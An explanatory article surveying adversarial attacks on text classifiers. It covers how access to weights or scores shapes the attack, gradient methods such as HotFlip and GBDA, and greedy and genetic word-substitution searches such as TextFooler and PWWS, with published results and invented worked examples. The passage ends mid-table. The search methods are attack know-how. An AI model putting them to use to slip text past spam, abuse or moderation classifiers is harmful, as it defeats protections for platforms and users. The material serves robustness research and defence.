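# Why Black-Box Attacks on Text Classifiers Proceed by Trial and Error

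## What can someone attacking a text classifier know and see?

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into a fixed set of categories. Email providers use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, online platforms to find abusive comments, and companies to tell praise from complaint in customer reviews. Most classifiers today learn from examples. A training procedure runs through many texts whose correct categories are known and adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the known categories.

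Spammers have long tried to get around such programs by misspelling words that filters associate with spam and padding their messages with words typical of legitimate mail. Biggio and Roli's *Wild Patterns* (2017) traces the academic study of these tricks to 2004, when researchers showed that a few careful changes could get a spam email past a simple filter while keeping the message readable. About ten years later, other researchers found a similar weakness in neural networks that classify images, and the altered inputs became known as "adversarial examples". Similar work on neural networks for text followed a few years later.

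How an attacker finds such changes depends on what they know about the classifier they are attacking, called the target model (or "victim model" in many papers), and on what it returns. An attacker with a full copy of the model can calculate which words matter, while anyone else has to find out by trial and error.

### From text to label

A classifier first tokenises the text, splitting it into tokens that may be characters, pieces of words or whole words. It then replaces each token with a list of numbers, passes the lists through several layers of arithmetic, and produces one score for each category. The scores usually add up to one, so people read them as degrees of confidence. The label f(x) of a text x is the category y with the highest score, F_y(x).

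A film-review classifier might compute 0.93 for "negative" and 0.07 for "positive" and return "negative". If someone changes a word and the scores move to 0.81 and 0.19, the label stays the same.

The arrangement of the layers is the model's architecture, and the numbers that training adjusts are its weights. Four types of model come up again and again in research on text attacks:

- A word-level convolutional network (WordCNN) slides small windows along the sentence and picks up short patterns of words wherever they occur. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, attacked a version with windows three, four and five words wide.
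- A long short-term memory network (LSTM) takes the words one after another and carries a running summary forward, so that earlier words affect how later ones count. The version in the same experiments ran over the sentence in both directions.
- BERT is a transformer, a network that computes each token's representation from all the other tokens at once, and its developers trained it on a large body of general text before anyone adapted it to a particular task. The common base version has 12 layers and 110 million weights.
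- A large language model can classify if the operator writes an instruction, adds the text, and takes the model's written reply as the label. This works without any training on the task, although operators can also fine-tune the model (train it further) on labelled examples.

The newest attack papers cover all these types. In *OASIS*, Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026) tested attacks on a WordCNN, an LSTM, a smaller relative of BERT, and the language model Qwen2.5, with and without fine-tuning.

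### When an altered text counts as an adversarial example

TextFooler, an attack program by Jin and colleagues, altered the film-review sentence "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." It replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully". The LSTM classifier gave the two versions opposite labels, though any reader would take both for complaints.

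That is the idea of an adversarial example: an input altered so that the model misclassifies it although a person would give it the same label as before. To search for such texts by computer, researchers need conditions that a program can check. For an original text x and an altered text x′, the usual ones are:

f(x′) ≠ f(x), Pert(x, x′) ≤ ρ, Sim(x, x′) ≥ τ

Pert is the perturbation rate, the share of the text's words that the attack changes. Sim measures how similar the two texts are in meaning, and ρ and τ are limits that the researchers choose. The search space is all the altered texts that the rules allow, and the attacker looks for one that the classifier mislabels.

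Whether an attack counts as a success depends on the limits chosen. In the film-review sentence, the attack changed three of twelve words, a perturbation rate of 25%. Jin and colleagues limit only similarity in their definition, so this counts as a success. It would be a failure under the rules of Chen and colleagues, who set ρ at 0.1, which allows only one changed word in twelve.

The similarity score also only approximates human judgement. Jin and colleagues computed it with a separate neural network that turns each sentence into a vector, and then had people check a sample. For 100 altered film reviews, people gave the original and altered versions the same label 92% of the time. In the remaining cases people changed their label too, so it is hard to say that the classifier made a mistake.

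Not everyone defines the term this way. Goodfellow, who coined it, wrote in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) that the field had no standard definition. He preferred to include any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, even if the change is large or the attempt fails. Papers also disagree on whether the new label must differ from the model's earlier answer or from the true category. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of attacks on image classifiers, points out that the two are equivalent if the attacker starts only from inputs that the model classifies correctly. That is normal practice for text as well.

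### Architecture, weights, training data and outputs

An attacker may or may not know each of four things about the target: its architecture, weights, training data, and outputs. These are easy to confuse, especially the architecture and the weights.

A formula from Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, helps to keep them apart. They write a trained model as the result of a procedure:

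h = train(architecture, training data, r)

Here r stands for the random choices made during training, such as the starting values of the weights. Someone who knows the architecture knows only one of the inputs that determine the final weights. BERT's architecture and original weights are public, but an operator who trains it further on private reviews ends up with 110 million weights that outsiders do not have. Even an attacker with the same reviews would normally get somewhat different weights, because r would differ.

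An attacker usually knows something about the training data. Biggio and Roli object to the phrase "zero knowledge" because an attacker at least knows what task the system performs, and can infer from that what kind of data it was trained on and what kind of change might affect it. For example, someone attacking a film-review classifier can guess that words of praise and blame matter more than the names of actors. Some studies give the attacker a little more information. In *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025), the attacker has 50 sample texts of the kind the target handles, but no access to its training set. With enough similar texts, an attacker can also train a surrogate model, a stand-in for the target that the attacker controls.

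The operator of a service decides which outputs to send back, so a company can keep every detail of its model secret and still return the exact score for each category. But anyone who has the architecture and the weights can run the model themselves and compute all its outputs.

### The ladder of access

Most research on text attacks assumes one of four levels of access.

| Access | What the attacker can see | Other names in papers |
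|---|---|---|
| White-box | Architecture, weights and everything computed from them | Gradient-based |
| Soft-label | A confidence score for each category | Score-based |
| Hard-label | The predicted label | Decision-based |
| No feedback | Nothing | Blind, non-interactive |

An attacker with white-box access can compute gradients, which measure how the scores respond to small changes in the numbers that represent each word. Few outsiders have such access to a commercial system. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, says the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case.

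The other three levels are all black-box, meaning the attacker sees at most the target's answers to the texts sent to it. Each text sent, together with its answer, is one query. In the soft-label setting, the attacker can see progress when changing a word lowers the "negative" score from 0.93 to 0.81. In the hard-label setting, the attacker sees only the label "negative" before and after the same change, and cannot tell whether the word mattered.

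Both settings occur in practice. Moraffah and Liu (2024), in *Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks*, considered scores the most common form of feedback from real services and named Microsoft's Azure as an example. A language model that replies with only a category name gives the attacker a hard label, even if it computes probabilities internally, and *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* assumes this kind of feedback. Some services fall between the two settings and return scores for only the few most likely categories.

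An attacker with the least access gets one attempt and cannot test it on the target first. Suya and colleagues give the example of a malware author whose program has to pass a filter on someone else's computer. For text, such an attacker can misspell words at random, paraphrase, or practise on a surrogate classifier and hope that the result also works on the target. Zang, Hou and colleagues (2020) judged in *Learning to Attack* that most blind attacks succeed too rarely, and that many of them also change the text's meaning.

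Moraffah and Liu compared label-only and score-based versions of an existing paraphrasing attack against BERT. On restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, the label-only version fooled the model on 48.9% of texts and the score-based version on 52.8%, a modest gain. Their own attack, which they designed around the scores from the start, reached 66.9%. The benefit of seeing scores seems to depend largely on how well the search uses them.

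Suya and colleagues built the strongest attack they could on image classifiers that return the top few scores, but it did worse than existing attacks that use only the label, even though the scores give an attacker more information. This is probably because researchers had put much more work into label-only attacks. The scores themselves can't have made the attack worse, because an attacker can always ignore them.

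Papers name these levels of access inconsistently. Ghosh and Rusert (2024), in *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research*, call access to scores "black-box" and mention that other papers call it "grey-box". *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) uses "grey-box" for all attacks that query the target and "black-box" for those that work through a surrogate, while *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) uses "grey-box" for the surrogate attacks. NIST calls an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights "grey-box", while Tramèr and colleagues call the same attacker "black-box". In *Defending against Adversarial Attack towards Deep Neural Networks via Collaborative Multi-task Training* (2018), the grey-box attacker knows both the architecture and the weights. Chen and colleagues (2026) discuss soft-label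 attacks under the heading "White-box Attacks".

Suya and colleagues found papers that reported beating an earlier attack after giving their own attacker more knowledge. When the earlier attack was given the same knowledge, the advantage often disappeared. Goodfellow had already asked in 2018 that papers on black-box attacks state exactly what access they give the attacker.

### Datasets and measures

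Researchers mostly run these experiments on public collections of labelled text, against classifiers they trained themselves. Four collections are especially common. The lengths below are averages Jin and colleagues report, and the last column shows how many words an attacker could change in a text of that length under a 10% limit.

| Dataset | Texts and categories | Average length in words | Changes allowed at 10% |
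|---|---|---|---|
| MR | Sentences from film reviews, positive or negative | 20 | 2 |
| AG News | News items in four topics | 43 | 4 |
| Yelp | Customer reviews, positive or negative | 152 | 15 |
| IMDB | Full film reviews, positive or negative | 215 | 21 |

The counts vary a little between papers. Chen and colleagues give 18 words for MR and 133 for Yelp. By either count, a Yelp review is about seven times as long as an MR sentence, so the attacker has far more places to make a change and far more to check.

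The main result of an experiment is the attack success rate, which is how often the attack finds an adversarial example for a text the model originally classified correctly. Many papers instead report the model's accuracy before and after the attack, and readers can calculate the success rate from those figures. When Jin and colleagues attacked BERT on 1,000 MR sentences, its accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5%. BERT labelled 860 sentences correctly before the attack and 115 after it, so the attack succeeded on 745 of the 860, or about 87%.

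Papers usually report the perturbation rate next to the success rate, but they average it over successful attacks only, so a low rate can make a weak attack look efficient. Chen and colleagues replaced the search method in their own attack with random search and tested it against the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on a set of texts from Yahoo. The success rate fell from 56.5% to 28.1%, and the perturbation rate also fell, from 4.4% to 3.3%. The perturbation rate fell because the weakened attack succeeded mostly on fragile texts, whose classification flips after a change or two.

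For attacks that use a surrogate model, the corresponding measure is the transfer rate, the share of adversarial examples made on one model that also fool another.

Attacks that query the target directly may also be limited in how many queries they can make. Services may charge for each query, cap the number per hour, or flag an unusual stream of near-identical texts. Recent papers therefore often fix a query budget, the largest number of queries an attack may use on one text. *PivotAttack* (2026) includes the budget in its definition of the hard-label problem, and Chen and colleagues set theirs at 1,000. If the attack finds nothing within the budget, the text counts as a failure, even if a longer search would have found an adversarial example.

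## What would access to the model's weights give the attacker?

With a copy of the model, an attacker has no query limits and can use gradients to estimate the effects of thousands of word changes at once. A black-box attacker has to send a query to learn the effect of each change.

### The gradient of the loss

To use gradients, an attacker first needs a single number for how close the model is to a mistake. This number is the loss, and a common choice is:

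J(x, y) = −log F_y(x)

Here y is the correct category and F_y(x) its score. In the film-review example, a score of 0.93 for "negative" gives a loss of 0.07. If changing a word lowers the score to 0.81, the loss rises to 0.21. With two categories, the predicted label flips once the loss passes 0.69, which corresponds to a score of 0.5.

The list of numbers that represents a word inside the model is its embedding. The gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding e_i of the i-th word is a list of the same length:

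g_i = ∂J/∂e_i

Each entry of g_i is the rate at which the loss would rise if the corresponding number in the embedding increased slightly. Computing these gradients takes two steps. A forward pass runs the model on the text as usual, and a backward pass then works from the loss back through the layers to the embeddings, producing the gradients for every word. The backward pass uses the weights of each layer, so an attacker who sees only the final scores cannot run one.

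### How HotFlip scores every swap at once

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used gradients to choose which characters or words to replace. Replacing word i with another word w moves the embedding from e_i to e_w. If the loss kept changing at the same rate over that whole distance, the change in loss would be:

J(x′) − J(x) ≈ (e_w − e_i) · g_i

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Suppose that embeddings had only two numbers, that the embedding of "dull" was (1.0, 0.5), and that its gradient was (0.4, −0.2). If the embedding of "slow" was (1.5, 0.0), the swap would change the embedding by (0.5, −0.5), and the estimate would be 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. If the embedding of "boring" was (0.8, 0.7), the estimate would be −0.12. The attacker would try "slow" first, because by this estimate "boring" would make the model more confident in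 the correct label.

The attacker can use the same gradient to assess every swap, so after one forward and one backward pass, they can score every word in the vocabulary at every position with simple arithmetic. A black-box attacker who wants the same ranking has to send a query for each swap. For a sentence of 20 words with 50 permitted replacements per word, choosing the first change takes 1,000 queries, which is the limit Chen and colleagues set for an entire text.

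The gap widens when an attack needs several changes. HotFlip uses a beam search, which keeps the b most promising versions of the text at each step and extends each by one more change. For r changes, it needs about b × r forward passes and as many backward passes. Testing every option by querying the model would multiply the forward passes by the length of the text and the size of the alphabet. With ten versions, five changes, a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70, HotFlip needs about 50 forward and 50 backward passes, while testing every option takes about 700,000 queries. Real black-box attacks take shortcuts instead of testing every option, but they still have to use queries to find out which parts of the text to change.

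Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on a classifier that reads AG News items character by character, and let the attack change at most 10% of the characters. For more than 90% of the items, the attack made the classifier choose a wrong label with a confidence of at least 0.9. In one case, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the label of an item about a South African township from "World" to "Sci/Tech". A black-box attacker who tried random character changes did much worse, but that is a weak baseline, so the comparison mostly shows that guided changes beat random ones.

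The speed also helps defenders, who have the weights of their own models and can generate adversarial examples to train on. HotFlip succeeded on 98.2% of texts against the ordinary classifier and on 95.6% after the classifier was trained with random character changes. Training with HotFlip's own changes lowered its success rate to 69.3%.

The method is still used. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) applies the word-embedding version of the formula in a defence that rewrites a language model's reasoning so that others learn less from copying it.

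### Why a gradient only estimates the effect of a swap

The formula is reliable for small movements, but a word swap is rarely small. Someone attacking an image classifier can change every pixel very slightly, recompute the gradient and repeat. An attacker can't change a word this gradually, because there is no word a hundredth of the way from "dull" to "slow". *CamoDocs* (2026), which uses the same estimate to write misleading documents for AI systems that look up information, describes a swap as a discrete jump between embeddings. The loss may level off or fall partway through the jump, so a swap estimated to raise the loss by 0.30 may raise it by only 0.05, or lower it.

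One swap can also change how much damage the next one does, so HotFlip recomputes the gradient after every change. Even with full access, nobody has a fast general method for finding the best combination of swaps. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier proof that the problem is NP-hard even for a mathematically simple class of classifiers.

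The gradient also doesn't measure meaning. The swap that raises the loss most in a positive review may well be "good" to "bad", which changes the correct label too. When Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a word-level sentiment classifier, they allowed only replacements with very similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and they didn't replace common function words. Even with all the weights, they found only 41 adversarial examples under these rules, about 2% of the texts that the model had classified correctly.

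Discreteness is a problem for black-box attackers as well. Against image classifiers, they can approximate the gradient by sending slightly altered images and comparing the scores, a standard approach that *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) tries to defend against. They can't do this with a text service, because it accepts only text, not slightly shifted embeddings. A soft-label query does show the exact effect of the swap it tests, whereas a backward pass roughly estimates the effects of all swaps. An attacker with the weights can use the gradient to shortlist swaps, then run the model on each one to get its exact effect.

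### GBDA: adjusting probabilities instead of words

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, found a way to take small steps after all. Their attack, GBDA, adjusts the probability of each possible token at each position, and picks actual tokens only at the end. It works as follows:

1. The attacker sets up a matrix Θ with one row for each position in the text and one column for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns each row into probabilities that add up to one. At the start, the original token has nearly all the probability: about 84% or 99% for a vocabulary of 30,000, depending on the setting.

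2. The attacker draws a sample from these probabilities. Picking one token outright would block the gradient, because a choice between tokens has no slope. GBDA therefore uses the Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise g to the matrix and produces a blend of tokens:

   π̃_ij = exp((Θ_ij + g_ij)/T) / Σ_v exp((Θ_iv + g_iv)/T)

The temperature T controls how evenly the blend weights the tokens. When T is near zero, almost all the weight falls on one token. The model receives the weighted average of the token embeddings, for example 90% "dull" and 10% "slow".

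3. The attacker computes a margin loss from the model's raw category scores φ, before the model converts them into probabilities:

   ℓ = max(φ_y − max_{k≠y} φ_k + κ, 0)

This is zero once some wrong category leads the correct one by at least κ, after which the attacker has no reason to damage the text further.

4. Two penalties keep the text readable. A language model scores how unlikely the sequence of tokens is, and a measure called BERTScore compares the tokens' meanings in context with those in the original. The full objective is:

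   L(Θ) = average of ℓ + λ_lm × (unlikelihood) + λ_sim × (1 − BERTScore)

   The two λ values set how much each penalty counts.

5. The attacker computes the gradient of this objective, adjusts Θ slightly, and repeats. Guo and colleagues used 100 rounds with ten samples in each. They then drew up to 100 real texts from the final probabilities and stopped at the first one that the model misclassified.

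Steps 2 to 5 require the model's weights. A commercial service would not accept a blend of "dull" and "slow" as input or return a gradient.

Guo and colleagues tested GBDA on a BERT classifier trained on AG News. The classifier's accuracy fell from about 94% (95.1% in their tables) to 2.5%. BERT-Attack, a black-box method that uses a second language model to generate replacements, reduced it to 10.6%. GBDA's texts were also more similar to the originals, scoring 0.82 against 0.63. On Yelp reviews, the two attacks were almost equal, reducing accuracy to 4.7% with GBDA and 5.1% with BERT-Attack.

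High similarity scores did not always mean that the text kept its meaning. In a news item about Turkey's talks on joining the European Union, GBDA changed "European Commission" to "eurozone Union" and made Barcelona the other party to the talks. The altered sentence was still grammatical, and the classifier's label changed from "World" to "Business".

### The same attacks in later comparisons

Some of GBDA's advantage over BERT-Attack may come from differences other than access to the weights. GBDA can choose any token in the vocabulary and adjusts all positions together, while BERT-Attack chooses from a list of candidates and changes words one after another.

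Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022) compared several attacks under a common limit of 25% changed words and added their own white-box method, TextGrad, which uses gradients to choose the positions to change and their replacements at the same time. Abad Rocamora and colleagues later ran many of the same attacks with default settings, alongside Charmer, their own black-box attack, which changes single characters. All three studies attacked BERT classifiers trained on AG News. The table gives attack success rates in percent, with those for the first study calculated from its accuracy figures.

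| Attack | Access | Guo and colleagues | Hou and colleagues | Abad Rocamora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | White-box | 97.4 | 70.3 | 42.1 |
| HotFlip | White-box | – | 49.3 | – |
| TextGrad | White-box | – | 74.5 | 85.9 |
| BERT-Attack | Black-box | 88.9 | 62.4 | 29.9 |
| TextFooler | Black-box | 86.8 | 59.4 | 79.0 |
| BBA | Black-box | – | 74.7 | – |
| Charmer | Black-box | – | – | 98.5 |

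GBDA's success rate ranges from 42% to 97% on the same dataset and type of model. Differences in limits and settings probably explain most of this range, and they matter more here than the difference between white-box and black-box access. In the second study, the best black-box attack matched the best white-box attack. In the third, Charmer beat all the other attacks, though it chose from a different set of changes.

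A fairer test keeps the permitted changes the same and varies only the search. Hou and colleagues ran a greedy black-box search over the same replacement candidates as TextGrad. On AG News it succeeded on 60.4% of texts, 14 percentage points below TextGrad. On SST-2, a dataset of film reviews, the gap was smaller when the attacks could change more words. With a limit of 5% of words, TextGrad succeeded on 31.6% of texts and the greedy search on 18.0%. With a limit of 30%, the figures were 95.8% and 90.1%. Gradients seem to help most when the attack can change only a few words. Some of TextGrad's advantage may instead come from choosing positions and replacements together, which the greedy search did not do.

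Abad Rocamora and colleagues made a similar comparison and got the opposite result. They built a version of Charmer that blends the embeddings of all the candidate sentences, much as GBDA blends tokens, uses gradients to shift weight towards the most damaging candidates, and finally picks the one with the most weight. This version succeeded on 86.9% of AG News items, while the ordinary Charmer, which runs the model on each candidate, succeeded on 98.5%. On a small dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, the success rates were 72.6% and 97.0%. The gradient version was somewhat faster, but on AG News it needed about twice as many character changes.

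Mixing sentences probably caused the failure. The most damaging mixture does at least as much harm as the most damaging single sentence, but it doesn't correspond to any actual text. Choosing the sentence with the largest share of the mixture can give one that does little harm on its own.

### When black-box scoring beat a gradient

An earlier study, *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018), also seemed to show that gradients were of little use. It introduced DeepWordBug, which ranks the words in a text by importance and then misspells the most important ones. The study compared several black-box ways of ranking words with a white-box baseline that ranked them by the size of their gradients, using the same kinds of misspelling in every case.

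Across eight datasets, the best black-box ranking reduced an LSTM classifier's accuracy by a relative 68% on average, compared with 16% for the gradient ranking. The gradient method's loss on AG News, where accuracy fell from 90.5% to 48.5%, is misprinted in the results table as 10% instead of 46%. Correcting this raises the gradient average to about 21%, still far below the black-box result. On spam emails, the gradient ranking did worse than picking words at random.

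Gao and colleagues concluded that the gradient is not a good measure of a word's importance. But their baseline used only half of the HotFlip formula. It measured how steep the loss was around each word and left out where the misspelling would move the word's embedding. The LSTM had a fixed vocabulary and gave almost any misspelled word the same "unknown" embedding, so the attacker knew in advance where each word would end up.

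Suppose one word has the gradient (3, 0) and misspelling it moves its embedding by (0, 2). The estimated change in loss is zero because the movement is at right angles to the gradient. Another word has the smaller gradient (1, 1) and moves by (2, 1), so its estimated change is 3. The baseline would misspell the first word, and HotFlip's formula would pick the second.

One of the black-box rankings replaced each word with "unknown" and recorded how far the score fell. This directly measured what the misspelling would do, and the attack using it reduced the LSTM's accuracy by 63%. Gao's result doesn't conflict with the GBDA result, because it counts against one crude use of gradients. GBDA uses gradients to choose the replacement as well as the position, recomputes them 100 times, and checks the finished texts on the model. An attacker with the weights could also have run DeepWordBug.

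### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has not settled what access to the weights gives an attacker, partly because few studies test white-box and black-box attacks on text classifiers under equal conditions. *WADBERT* (2026) describes a BERT-based classifier that separates harmful web requests from harmless ones, and reports results for both kinds of attack. The strongest attack was A2T-MLM, a white-box method that ranks words by their gradients and takes replacements from a language model. It succeeded on 35.1% of requests in one dataset and 36.3% in the other. The best black-box attack succeeded on 24.5% and 31.3%, and changed a much larger share of each request.

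A2T-MLM also ran the target less often, about 7 times per adversarial example on the first dataset, compared with 19 or more for the black-box attacks. These counts leave out the work of computing gradients, so they are not directly comparable. Nobody checked whether the altered requests were still valid or still harmful, so the real success rates may be lower. Even so, the result suggests that ranking words by gradient can work better than it did for Gao and colleagues, at least on a different kind of model and with different replacements.

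*Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025), however, found its own black-box attack more efficient than a white-box attack from the A2T family. In tests on detectors of machine-written text, the black-box attack needed about 63 queries per success, roughly a quarter of what the A2T attack and other competing methods used.

Gradient attacks can also take a lot of computing to set up. *SPARTA* (2025) adapted GBDA to models that mark regions of an image according to a written instruction. Finding good settings took about 31 hours on 24 high-end graphics processors.

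### Direction, speed and final success

Without the weights, an attacker has no estimate of which word swaps will help until they start sending queries, and each query they use to find the important words leaves one fewer for testing replacements.

Attacking without the weights takes more runs of the target model, but not necessarily more computing time, because each gradient step takes longer than a query. Hou and colleagues measured about 1 second per text for TextFooler, which doesn't use gradients, compared with 4 for TextGrad and 11 for GBDA, which do. For someone attacking a service, the number of runs usually matters more, because each run is a query.

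Published results are mixed on whether having the weights makes attacks succeed more often. In principle, an attacker with the weights can never do worse, because they can run any black-box attack on their own copy and use gradients as well. When a published white-box attack loses to a black-box one, as with Charmer, the reason is the white-box attack's search method. Where the permitted changes were the same, TextGrad, which uses gradients, had a success rate up to about 14 percentage points higher than attacks without them, and the gap was smaller when the attacks could change more words.

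The same altered texts fool the model whether or not the attacker has the weights needed to compute a gradient. An attacker with unlimited queries could find them all by testing the whole search space. An attacker limited to 1,000 queries can test only a tiny part of it, so success depends on how well they choose which texts to send.

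## How does the search work when the classifier returns confidence scores?

An attacker who sees confidence scores can keep and build on each change that lowers the correct category's score, even while the label stays the same.

Most attacks of this kind use a greedy search, which takes the best step it can find each time and never undoes one. TextFooler, PWWS and BERT-Attack first rank the words of the text by how much the classifier relies on them, then replace the top-ranked words one at a time until the label changes.

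### Ranking words by the fall in score

To find out how much a word matters, the attacker can delete it, send the rest of the text and see how far the score falls. In TextFooler, Jin and colleagues define the importance of a word w as:

I(w) = F_y(x) − F_y(x without w)

If a classifier scores a review 0.93 for "negative", and 0.70 once the word "dull" is deleted, TextFooler gives "dull" an importance of 0.23. When deleting a word changes the label, TextFooler also adds the rise in the new label's score, which moves that word towards the top of the ranking. Ranking the words takes one query for the original text and one for each word.

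*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) ranks words in the same way, except that it replaces the word with a mask, a marker for a missing word, instead of deleting it.

The ranking shows which words this classifier relies on, and the attacker gets it without knowing whether the classifier is an LSTM or a transformer. Often there are only a few such words. BERT-Attack changed only 4.4% of the words in IMDB film reviews on average, and Li and colleagues concluded that the classifier judged long reviews by a few words.

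However, Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021) point out in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* that deleting a word also changes the meaning of the text. Part of the drop in score may come from the oddness of the remaining text rather than the importance of the word.

A word can also matter a great deal and still be a poor one to replace, because all its synonyms may be just as negative. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, designed PWWS to take this into account. PWWS ranks the i-th word by:

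H_i = softmax(S)_i × ΔP_i

S_i is the fall in score when "unknown" replaces word i, and ΔP_i is the largest fall that any of the word's synonyms causes. To calculate ΔP_i, PWWS has to test every synonym of every word before it makes its first change.

### Choosing the replacements

TextFooler starts with the most important word and collects up to 50 of its closest synonyms. It drops those that are a different part of speech or change the meaning of the sentence too much, according to a similarity score. These checks run on the attacker's computer, so they use no queries. TextFooler then queries the classifier once for each remaining synonym, with that synonym in place of the word. If any synonyms change the label, it picks the one that keeps the sentence closest to the original. Otherwise it keeps the synonym that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the original label and moves on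 to the next word.

BERT-Attack gets its replacements from a language model, which processes the whole text once and predicts words that fit each position. Li and colleagues leave the original word visible because, if they hid the last word of "I like the cat", the model could just as well predict "dog". The model also doesn't reliably distinguish synonyms from opposites, so for sentiment classifiers they remove opposites with a dictionary.

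### A worked example with 20 words

Take an invented review of 20 words: "The slow plot is dull and the acting is flat, but the camera work is fine and the music lovely." Ten of the words carry most of the meaning ("slow", "plot", "dull", "acting", "flat", "camera", "work", "fine", "music" and "lovely"). If each has nine permitted synonyms, each position has ten options, including the original word, so there are 10^10 possible texts. Testing them all at 1,000 queries a second would take almost four months.

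A greedy search in the style of TextFooler might go like this:

| Step | Replacement kept | "Negative" score | Queries so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the original | – | 0.93 | 1 |
| Delete each word in turn | – | 0.93 | 21 |
| Try nine synonyms for "dull" | "dreary" | 0.74 | 30 |
| Try nine synonyms for "flat" | "subdued" | 0.58 | 39 |
| Try nine synonyms for "slow" | "unhurried" | 0.46 | 48 |

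The label changes after 48 queries. If the search had to go through all ten words, it would need at most 1 + 20 + 90 = 111 queries. Ten of the ranking queries are of little use, because they test words such as "the" and "is" that the attack won't replace. TextFooler removes these words from the list only after ranking them.

PWWS would use 111 queries on the same review before making any change, and up to nine more to combine the replacements. It uses more queries than TextFooler when two or three changes are enough, but it bases its ranking on more information.

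### What a greedy search misses

The greedy search needs few queries because it covers very little of the search space. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data*, give a formula for how many texts such a search can reach. For the 20-word review, it can reach 91 of the ten billion possible texts, counting the original.

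This works well if each replacement lowers the score by about the same amount whatever the other words are. Often it doesn't, because the classifier reads words in combination. Suppose that "muted" is another synonym for "dull", and that the scores are as follows:

| | "flat" stays | "flat" becomes "subdued" |
|---|---|---|
| "dull" stays | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| "dull" becomes "dreary" | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| "dull" becomes "muted" | 0.80 | 0.41 |

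"Muted" and "subdued" together change the label, perhaps because the two words often appear together in favourable reviews of quiet films. The greedy search never tests this pair because it chooses "dreary", which gives the lower score (0.74 rather than 0.80), and doesn't revisit that choice. In the example above, the search needed a third change to succeed. It would have failed if "slow" and the other words had no useful synonyms.

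The ranking can go wrong in a similar way. If a review contains both "dull" and "boring", and either word alone keeps the "negative" score high, deleting just one barely changes the score. Both words end up near the bottom of the list, even though replacing both might change the label.

Lee and colleagues give the example of a Yelp review that begins "Food is fantastic and exceptionally clean!" TextFooler changed four words, including "exceptionally" to "awfully" and "movie" to "footage", and left "fantastic" unchanged. Their own attack changed two, "fantastic" to "gorgeous" and "clean" to "unpolluted". Both attacks made BERT classify the review as negative.

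### Genetic search

A population search keeps many altered versions of the text at once, so an early choice doesn't commit it to a single path. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, used a genetic algorithm, which works as follows:

1. The attacker makes 60 altered copies of the text. For each copy, the algorithm picks a word at random and finds up to eight near-synonyms. A language model narrows these to the four that best fit the context, and the attacker queries the target to find the most damaging one.
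2. If any copy changes the label, the search stops.
3. Otherwise the best copy goes into the next generation unchanged. To fill the other 59 places, the algorithm picks pairs of copies, favouring those with better scores, and makes a "child" from each pair by taking every word at random from one parent or the other.
4. The algorithm changes one more word in each child, as in step 1, and returns to step 2. It gives up after 20 generations.

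In the invented review, a copy with "muted" and another with "subdued" could both survive the first round, and their child could inherit both words. The search uses about 240 queries per generation, or nearly 5,000 if it runs to the end.

Alzantot and colleagues reported a 97% success rate against an LSTM trained on IMDB reviews, compared with 52% for a greedy baseline. But the baseline picked words at random instead of ranking them, so the result is weak evidence of how genetic search compares with TextFooler.

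Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, compared several searches more fairly by running them on the same search spaces, which papers introducing a new search method had often failed to do. The table shows their results against BERT with replacements from HowNet, a dictionary that describes words by small units of meaning.

| Search | Yelp: success rate | Yelp: queries | MR: success rate | MR: queries |
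|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, ranked by deletion | 91.9% | 364 | 53.6% | 59 |
| Greedy, ranked as in PWWS | 95.1% | 1,300 | 73.6% | 205 |
| Full greedy | 93.2% | 3,668 | 78.6% | 214 |
| Beam search, 8 versions | 95.6% | 19,810 | 81.2% | 632 |
| Genetic | 89.3% | 11,015 | 80.0% | 1,670 |
| Particle swarm | 96.6% | 62,346 | 82.4% | 2,039 |

After each change, full greedy search tests every replacement for every remaining word again instead of following a fixed order, so the number of tests grows with the square of the text's length. Particle swarm optimisation is another population search, in which each version also takes words from the best versions found so far.

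On the short MR sentences, ranking by deletion missed many adversarial examples that the other searches found. Taking the synonyms into account, as PWWS does, closed most of the gap. On long Yelp reviews, the simple ranking did almost as well as any other search, probably because a long text offers many other ways to succeed after a poor choice. The genetic algorithm used 30 times as many queries on these reviews and succeeded less often.

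### TextFooler's results in 2019

TextFooler showed how little a greedy search needs to succeed. Jin and colleagues attacked three kinds of classifier on five datasets, including one of real and fake news articles. Each table cell gives the classifier's accuracy before and after the attack, in percent, with the average number of queries in brackets.

| Dataset | WordCNN | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
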